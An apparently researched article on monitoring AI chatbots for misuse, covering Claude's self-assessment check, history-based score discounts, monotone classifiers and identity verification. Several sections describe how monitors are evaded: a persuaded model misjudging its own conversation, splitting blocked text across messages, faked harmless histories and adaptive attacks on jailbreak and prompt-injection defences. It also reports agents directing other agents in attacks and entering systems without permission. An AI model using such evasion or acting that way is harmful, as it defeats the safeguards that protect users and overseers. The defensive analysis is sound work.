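*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or Claude's answers, and neither carries over into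 the rest of the conversation.

The check needs little computation because Claude has just processed the same text. A language model keeps its intermediate results in a temporary store, the KV cache, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a short answer. A separate guard model would have to process the conversation from the beginning. According to a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, self-assessment added less than 2% to the computation on live traffic, while some separate safety models need nearly a quarter as much computation as the service itself.

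凤凰网 also describes the training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude only on these assessments, not on the conversations before them, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to produce harmful material. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, detecting violations, classifying them correctly, noting refusals and choosing a priority close to the stronger model's.

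On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96% at the same false positive rate. The two tests presumably used different conversations, since the largest model's 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%. Claude could also recognize types of misuse missing from its training. When the researchers left out all examples of cyberattacks or fraud, it detected nearly as many cases of the omitted type as before.

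These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, a stronger language model with detailed instructions, not with a person who had investigated each user. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and this reference model flags 800 of them. Self-assessment would catch 78% of the 800, or 624, plus an unknown number of the other 200. If a convincing nursing history misleads both classifiers, the conversation doesn't count as a miss. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags would count as a false positive. Since Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger Claude model, the two may well miss some of the same harmful conversations.

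Evidence from investigations doesn't depend on that reference. Anthropic used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, this included more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led investigators to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that self-assessment adds to the other methods, but not what share of all misuse it finds.

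### From flags to accounts

A false positive rate of 1% would be very high for a classifier that blocks. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged only 0.05% of queries in its live trial. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, self-assessment with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 conversations in every million and correctly flag 78, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. If 1 in 100 were harmful, about 44% would be correct.

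凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system groups flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. This can filter out most isolated false flags. If an honest user has 20 conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 18%, but the chance of at least three is only 0.1%. The real benefit will be smaller, because false flags cluster among people who ask about sensitive subjects.

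Counting flags is also unfair to large customers. A company whose software holds 100,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 1,000 false flags at that rate, far more than most attackers would. Dividing the number of flags by the number of conversations would be fairer, but it would also let an attacker dilute the result with harmless conversations. Choosing between the running sum and the mean of a conversation's scores involves the same tradeoff. The priority scores may help, since a large customer should have many mild false alarms and few severe ones.

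### When a manipulated model judges itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a user can bias Claude's assessment of their conversation. If the user has convinced Claude that a weapon is a harmless classroom exercise, Claude may make the same mistake when asked whether the conversation was safe. A small guard model may understand less, but the user hasn't spent the whole conversation persuading it to cooperate.

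With self-assessment, the assistant and the check can therefore fail together. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer 10% of the time. If self-assessment misses 22% of these answers, as it did with conversations in the reference test, the attack succeeds unnoticed 2.2% of the time. But if the assessor accepts the same argument the assistant did and misses 80% of the answers, the attack succeeds unnoticed 8% of the time. The test covered many kinds of conversation, including ones in which Claude refused, so its 78% detection rate doesn't show how well Claude judges a conversation that has already misled it.

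One experiment shows that the method is weak against people who can test it. When the researchers used self-assessment to block replies immediately, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. The article says this is because attackers can learn from a block which wording triggered it, then keep changing the wording until something works. A manipulated assessor would produce the same result, and the two figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

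Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for monitoring, where attackers get no immediate response to learn from. This addresses repeated testing but not persuasion, because a story that convinces Claude will work even if the attacker never learns that Claude was checking. Attackers also had little reason to prepare such stories for the assessor before Anthropic published the method in October. O'Shei expects companies that use self-assessment to keep independent controls that the model can't override by arguing.

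### Patterns across requests

Self-assessment judges one conversation at a time, and the nightly grouping only counts the results. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards look for attacks whose individual requests seem harmless. They serve organizations with a zero data retention agreement, which normally prevents Anthropic from keeping their Claude conversations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the older safeguards for these customers screened each request separately. Anthropic released the new system in public beta in November 2026.

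The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan them there for patterns across requests. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither the prompts nor the replies, and the customer's security team investigates. As an example of what such a system needs to detect, Pogorelec describes an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. The monitoring also covers agents that break into a system their user never asked them to enter.

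Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions another reason to compare requests over time. Some attackers steal a company's login details and use Claude as if they were its employees. These thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A long harmless record helps by showing what is normal for the account, so a sudden departure from it raises suspicion. A history discount would instead make the thief's requests seem less suspicious because of the employees' good behaviour.

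Pogorelec's report gives no error rates for the system, and the system's privacy protections make them harder to collect. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, and Anthropic can't train its classifiers on them. Only the customer can determine whether an alert was a false alarm. This arrangement suits a company trying to catch an employee who misuses Claude or an outsider using a stolen password. It would be much less useful if the company itself were misusing Claude, because the alert would go to the people responsible. Checks on individual requests would still apply in that case.

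### Monitoring at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's two-stage system for GPT-6 Astra, described at the beginning, uses context differently. The first stage checks only the subject of the conversation, and a reasoning model then judges what the reply would let someone do. An hour of nursing questions about poisons can't help a later question pass the first stage, because those questions are themselves about a monitored subject and make a closer check more likely. The reasoning model might still give the history too much weight, and an attacker might try to get past the first stage by hiding the subject under a lot of unrelated text.

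With some filters, a harmless conversation history gives almost no reason to discount a flag. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for images that may show child sexual abuse, which Google runs on requests to the Claude models it hosts, separately from the filters that Anthropic supplies. The earlier conversation doesn't change what such an image shows. Google also operates the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for the Claude services it manages, as Amazon does on Bedrock, so the company that built a model isn't always the one that monitors its use.

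Microsoft stores Copilot conversations on its own servers, so a filter can read an accurate transcript. Having that transcript doesn't determine whether the filter should become more lenient after a harmless conversation.

### Chat moderation on Roblox

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies that run the services, but *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) is an outside study of a live filter. Roblox is an online gaming platform popular with children, and its filter replaces forbidden words or phrases in players' messages with hash signs before anyone else sees them. The users were talking to one another, not to an AI, but their tactics for evading the filter resemble those people use against chatbot classifiers.

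The researchers recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and used software to turn the video into text, which gave them about two million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of about 4% of the messages. The researchers divided the text into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, long enough to preserve some context but short enough for a language model to use well. The blocks only roughly match conversations, because as many as 48 players could share a chat window.

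The researchers then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for unsafe material that Roblox's filter had let through. On 2,000 blocks that people had labelled, it found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. The researchers therefore focused on the blocks it was most confident about, read samples from each category of harm, and judged 322 of 440 to be unsafe. They had chosen these samples to find new patterns, so they can't be used to estimate the overall rate of harm.

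Many of the failures depended on context. A question about someone's age or their account on another platform may look ordinary alone but worrying as part of an adult's attempt to win a child's trust. Kaushik and Hasan also studied 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had already masked. The most common way around the filter was to split the forbidden text across several messages. One user asked for another's phone number and, after the request was masked, sent "numbe" and "r" as separate messages. Others changed spellings or tried several versions until one appeared unmasked. Users can see immediately from the hash signs which attempt has failed, just as someone attacking a chatbot can see when a request is blocked.

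Because the same users kept breaking the rules, Kaushik and Hasan conclude that Roblox judges mainly single messages and takes little account of a user's record. This is plausible but hard to verify from outside, because Roblox might use the record for penalties that don't show up in the chat. The 94 users were also a selected group, each with at least seven masked messages.

The researchers recommend judging a moving window of messages, but warn that doing this for everyone could require too much computing. They suggest reserving a slower model with a longer context for users whose messages the filter has masked repeatedly, and sharing records of that masking between games. Under this approach, a user's history can increase scrutiny but not reduce it.

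The study can't show whether context would have reduced false alarms. Roblox replaces masked words with hash signs, so outsiders can't tell how often it masked something harmless. The researchers measured only what the filter missed, so a filter that masked every message would have received a perfect score.

### Misuse that nobody has labelled

An operator can read what its filters blocked, but it doesn't know how much misuse they missed. It can measure errors on a test set, where someone has labeled which items are harmful. Anthropic did this for a classifier it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful queries in tests and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of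 96%.

If both figures describe the same test, missed attacks would account for all the errors, so about three-quarters of the queries must have been harmful, whereas real traffic is almost entirely harmless. Even if a test of 100 harmless queries produced no false alarms, the true false positive rate could still be about 3%, which is far too high for a classifier that checks millions of conversations. Anthropic has since run the classifier on Claude's traffic and reports that early data "suggests" it works well there, which is encouraging but much less precise than the test result.

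Published cases of real misuse cannot replace a labelled sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples. Only one case involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers may have kept other attackers away, or Anthropic may have missed them. Fable 5 had also been available for less than three months when the period ended.

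Anthropic reviewed its contractors' conversations after finding that its biological weapons filters had not been running on them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations had potentially dangerous applications.

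Knowing who had written the messages explained 95% of the flags, more reliably than any amount of polite conversation could have. But that knowledge can also mislead. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 one of its contractors could probably have hired a malicious person as a red-teamer, and that person's transcripts would have been among the 378. Staff read a random 30 of these, so if exactly one of the 378 had come from a real attacker, they would have had about an 8% chance of picking it.

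## Designs that limit what history can excuse

A service can read the conversation history and still limit what an attacker gains by faking it. Researchers have tested only some of the ways to do this, most thoroughly in malware detection, where attackers have long hidden harmful programs by adding harmless code to them.

### Classifiers that ignore signs of innocence

A monotone classifier is one whose score never falls when someone adds to the input. In malware detection, the input is usually a list of features, such as the files a program opens, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. If program *x*′ has every feature of program *x*, and perhaps some others, a monotone classifier *f* guarantees that

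*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

An attacker who can only add features to a program can't hide it from a monotone classifier that already detects it. The simplest such classifier adds up the weights of the features and allows no negative weights.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotonic classifier for Windows programs. The guarantee fails if attackers can easily remove suspicious features, so the researchers examined 13 categories of features used by an earlier detector and kept eight, one of them only in part. For example, they kept file operations, because ransomware has to open the files it encrypts, but dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because attackers can change those easily.

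The classifier could still use evidence of innocence that was hard to fake. For example, one feature recorded whether a program *lacked* a digital signature from a trusted company such as Microsoft or Dell. An attacker can't easily obtain such a signature, and removing one can only raise the score.

The researchers trained the monotone classifier on scans made before a given date, tested it on the next 40,000 scans, and repeated this for five dates. On average it caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The monotone classifier also had fewer features, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

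Incer and colleagues then flagged a program if either classifier did. With stricter thresholds for each, the pair caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, which attackers couldn't have hidden by adding features, though they could still have hidden the other 17%.

Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocked malware that the other models missed. Microsoft's models ignore digital signatures because some attackers had obtained trusted certificates by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues had trusted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the study's data, so a newly obtained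 certificate wouldn't have helped an attacker.

A more recent experiment shows that the whole system has to be monotone. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested Android malware detectors that convert each feature into 200 numbers and keep the highest value in each position, so adding features can't lower any of these values. Yet an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could disguise 96.5% of the malware it had caught, because its final step counted some high values as evidence that an app was harmless. When the researchers allowed only non-negative weights in that step, the attacker never succeeded. A misuse classifier that keeps the highest score from any turn would have the same weakness if a later stage lowered the overall score in response to harmless turns.

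The monotonicity constraint reduced the malware detector's F1 substantially, from 0.481 to 0.384, when nobody was attacking. The researchers also let the attacker disguise all the malware while the detectors kept learning from some of the disguised samples. The unconstrained detector became much harder to evade, but its F1 fell to 0.367, slightly below the monotone detector's, which stayed at 0.384.

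Conversations are harder to handle than lists of features because one message can change what another means. A strictly monotone misuse classifier couldn't lower its score for "How much would be lethal?" even if the conversation showed that the question was about a dog and chocolate. Like the maximum rule, it wouldn't help the nursing student. Any reduction in false alarms would have to come from elsewhere, such as the clearer rules in Anthropic's biology update.

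### A cap on the discount

A less strict design scores each message twice, once alone and once with the conversation. If the context makes the message look worse, the service uses the higher score. If the context makes it look better, the service lowers the score by no more than a fixed amount *d*:

final score = max(score in context, score alone − *d*).

Suppose a message scores 0.8 alone and 0.3 after a long harmless history, and the service flags anything at 0.5 or above. A classifier that used only the score in context would clear it. A monotone classifier would keep the score at 0.8 or higher and flag it. A classifier with a maximum discount of 0.2 would score it max(0.3, 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6 and also flag it. The table compares this message with two others.

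| Score alone | Score in context | Using context only | No discount | Maximum discount of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Cleared | Flagged | Flagged at 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | Cleared | Flagged | Cleared at 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged at 0.8 |

"No discount" here means taking the higher of the two scores. This rule isn't quite monotone, because harmless turns could still cancel suspicion that came from earlier turns. In the last row, they might lower the score in context from 0.8 back to 0.3. Scoring the message with several lengths of history and keeping the highest score would make this cancellation harder.

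The capped rule flags a message if it scores at least 0.5 in context or at least 0.7 alone. Incer and colleagues tested a combined classifier with the same structure. Even with a perfect history, an attacker has to keep the request's score alone below 0.7 to avoid a flag. A developer can therefore estimate the worst case by counting the harmful requests that score below 0.7 alone, without predicting what histories attackers will write.

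In the earlier example, a classifier raised about 1,000 false alarms and 90 true ones, and a fifth of the false alarms followed nursing coursework. Suppose that 60% of the false alarms but only 10% of the true ones score below 0.7 without the history, and that coursework always brings the score in context below 0.5. An unlimited discount would remove 200 false alarms, while the capped discount would remove 120. If every attacker faked coursework, the unlimited discount would miss all 90 attacks and the capped discount would miss nine. The 60% and 10% figures are invented, and the capped design is worthwhile only if false alarms are more likely than attacks to be borderline.

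Attackers could also reword a request until it scored 0.69, which should be easier than getting it below 0.5. Or they could paste the coursework into the same message as the request, which would lower the stand-alone score too. The stand-alone classifier therefore needs protection against padding, such as scoring long messages in segments. The cap also has to apply to the history as a whole, because a discount of 0.2 for every harmless turn would soon clear any request.

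The cap could depend on the possible harm, with no discount for the gravest harms. If one kind of attack would do a thousand times as much damage as another, halving the probability of misuse still leaves its expected harm 500 times as high. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction for verified users. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, customers can't apply to unlock activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

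This exception would most burden researchers who handle dangerous material for good reasons. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Attackers would also try to make a grave request look milder, so the service would have to judge the category from the reply as well as the request.

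Capped discounts appear untested on misuse classifiers. The malware results suggest the structure can work, but they don't show how much a cap would reduce false alarms in chat.

### Letting history choose the response

A service could also respond less strictly to a suspicious message when the history is harmless, without clearing the message entirely. In the worked example, it might refuse the request if there were no history but send it to a weaker model if the score in context was 0.3. An attacker who faked the history would then get only the weaker model's answer.

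Anthropic already uses fallback for flagged biology requests to Fable 5, though it hasn't said that the choice depends on a user's history. By August 2026 those requests went to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology and less useful to a malicious user. The protection depends on that difference in capability, so a service has to reassess the protection whenever it upgrades the weaker model. Fallback mostly burdens honest experts. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

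A clarifying question may serve honest users better, if the service chooses it carefully. Asking what kind of help the user needs is more useful than asking "Why do you want to know?", which invites a false answer that the service can't check. After the ricin question, the model could ask whether someone may have swallowed the poison, and give emergency advice in the same message so that a real victim doesn't lose time. If nobody has, it could offer a general account of symptoms for coursework. Each possible reply should be safe even if the user is lying.

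History could also affect how soon a person reviews a flagged conversation. Changing the review order doesn't stop the first harmful answer, so it suits misuse that takes many requests, such as running a scam, better than misuse that needs only one. An attacker with a harmless history would have their flagged conversations reviewed last. Reviewing some of those conversations at random would keep attackers from relying on the delay.

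Fallback and human review are deployed, but using a harmless history to choose between responses is still a proposal. Its main advantage is that mistakes do less harm. If the system wrongly suspects a student, the student gets a weaker answer or an extra question. An attacker it wrongly trusts doesn't get the strong model's full help.

### Counting only records that the provider holds

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a classifier that attackers can't evade. The first uses a monotone classifier with features that attackers can only increase. The second works with any classifier, as long as it uses only features that attackers can hardly change.

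For a chat service, the second approach means that only turns the provider has stored or signed can lower the misuse score, which prevents fabricated transcripts from lowering it. Other turns could still raise the score or help explain what the user meant. The restriction would disadvantage honest developers who edit their transcripts and customers whose agreements prevent the provider from storing anything.

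Even in stored turns, the user can influence what the model writes. If a user asks the model to address them as "nurse", the word will appear in the model's replies, although nobody has checked that the user is a nurse. The provider should therefore rely on facts it recorded itself, such as the account's age, earlier alarms and payment history.

Malware detectors have stronger reputation evidence than chatbot misuse classifiers do. The feature that the monotone classifier of Incer and colleagues used most often was a reputation score from the security company Symantec, based on how often a program had run on other people's computers. To improve that score, an attacker would have to get the program onto many machines, whereas a chatbot account's good record doesn't depend on other people.

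Storing and signing conversations are established techniques, but no published experiment seems to have measured how limiting the discount to verified turns affects false alarms or missed attacks.

### Verified identity instead of claims in the chat

Some attackers have the expertise that a harmless history suggests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. One connected through virtual infrastructure in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. A conversation might correctly suggest that such a person was a virologist, but it wouldn't establish who employed them or what the work was for.

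Verification programmes check some of this outside the chat. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 2026, each relaxing Claude's cybersecurity safeguards for certain kinds of work.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Main entry conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | None by default | Identity or business verification, description of the work, basic account security |
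| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to find weaknesses | Organizations | 75 | Evidence of a professional testing team, background checks, stricter security |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent client reference, contract or report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. By the same standard, a user's claim in a chat to be a security researcher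 is very weak evidence.

Approved users are still subject to other checks. Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data, and people can review automated safety flags. Every tier prohibits extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Safeguards in other fields stay the same, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access.

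Several of the rules address the risk that someone other than the approved user will benefit. Organizations must replace API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require login methods that resist phishing. Companies need separate approval to use the programme for their customers, and in an approved managed service those customers never prompt the model. Anthropic may also refuse an organization if its capabilities could be diverted or a government could compel it to share access.

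Biologists can apply to a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI offers special access for the life sciences to selected institutions with which it has service agreements. It considers each institution's biosafety, security controls and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the models still block help with weapons.

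OpenAI's terms for biology research also tie permission to a purpose, limiting customers to legitimate research that their institution has authorized and that they described in their application. A monitor can then compare requests with that description. If a laboratory approved for vaccine work starts asking how to make a toxin more stable in air, its verified identity shouldn't excuse the request.

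These programmes are in use, but that doesn't show how well they separate honest users from attackers. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some wrongful blocks but gives no rate. The fraudulent certificates Microsoft found suggest that attackers can pass identity checks too. Verification also leaves many people out. Anthropic's cyber programme isn't available on the free plan, and reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A nursing student with one question about ricin is unlikely to apply for verification.

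### How to test a history discount

A developer who wants to give a history discount has to measure how many false alarms it removes and how many more harmful requests it lets through. The developer should count false alarms on real harmless conversations, because thresholds that work on artificial chats can fail badly on real ones. The sample should include enough nursing, chemistry and security conversations to show whether the discount helps the people the classifier interrupts most.

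To measure the additional misses, the developer can place the same harmful requests, word for word, after different harmless histories.

| What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Length | 1, 5, 20 and 100 harmless turns |
| Topic | Unrelated conversation, the same field, a cover story that fits the request |
| Origin | Real conversations, chats written by a language model, transcripts invented for an API request |

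These options make 36 combinations. Testing 200 harmful requests with each combination, and once without any history, would require 7,400 judgments from the classifier, which a developer could easily automate. The worst combination matters more than the average because attackers who discover it will use it. For example, the share of missed requests might rise from 10% to 12% on average but to 60% after a certain kind of cover story.

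The developer should also compare the discount with raising the threshold. Suppose the discount removes 30% of false alarms and raises the share of harmful requests missed by four percentage points. If a higher threshold removes the same 30% and raises that share by only three points, the service would be better off without the discount. The developer should then place the same histories before harmless questions that resemble the harmful requests. If scores fall equally for the harmful requests and the harmless questions, the classifier is probably reacting to the presence of harmless text rather than using it to tell them apart.

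Even a large fixed test can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all attacks. Using plenty of computing power and attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that had let through about 1% of attacks in a fixed test set let through more than 95% of the adaptive attacks.

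The 12 defences included four classifiers that look for prompt injection. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. The attacking software received each classifier's confidence score, which a live service would normally hide. However, many of the successful messages looked ordinary, so the classifiers couldn't have caught them without raising more false alarms.

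Nasr and colleagues explain that developers often build defences using examples of known attacks. Good results on similar examples may then show only that the defence has learned those examples, while real attackers will try something else. A test of a history discount therefore needs attackers who know that harmless turns can lower the score. They should be able to write their own histories, reword the request and try again after each block, with at least as much feedback as the live service would give.

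Some of these attackers should be people. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every defence. A developer should report the most successful strategy and the effort it took, because an average over hundreds of attempts would hide a single method that works every time. Nasr and colleagues caution that a defence may still be insecure even if a strong test fails to break it. The developer would need to repeat the test after retraining the classifier or changing the size of the discount.
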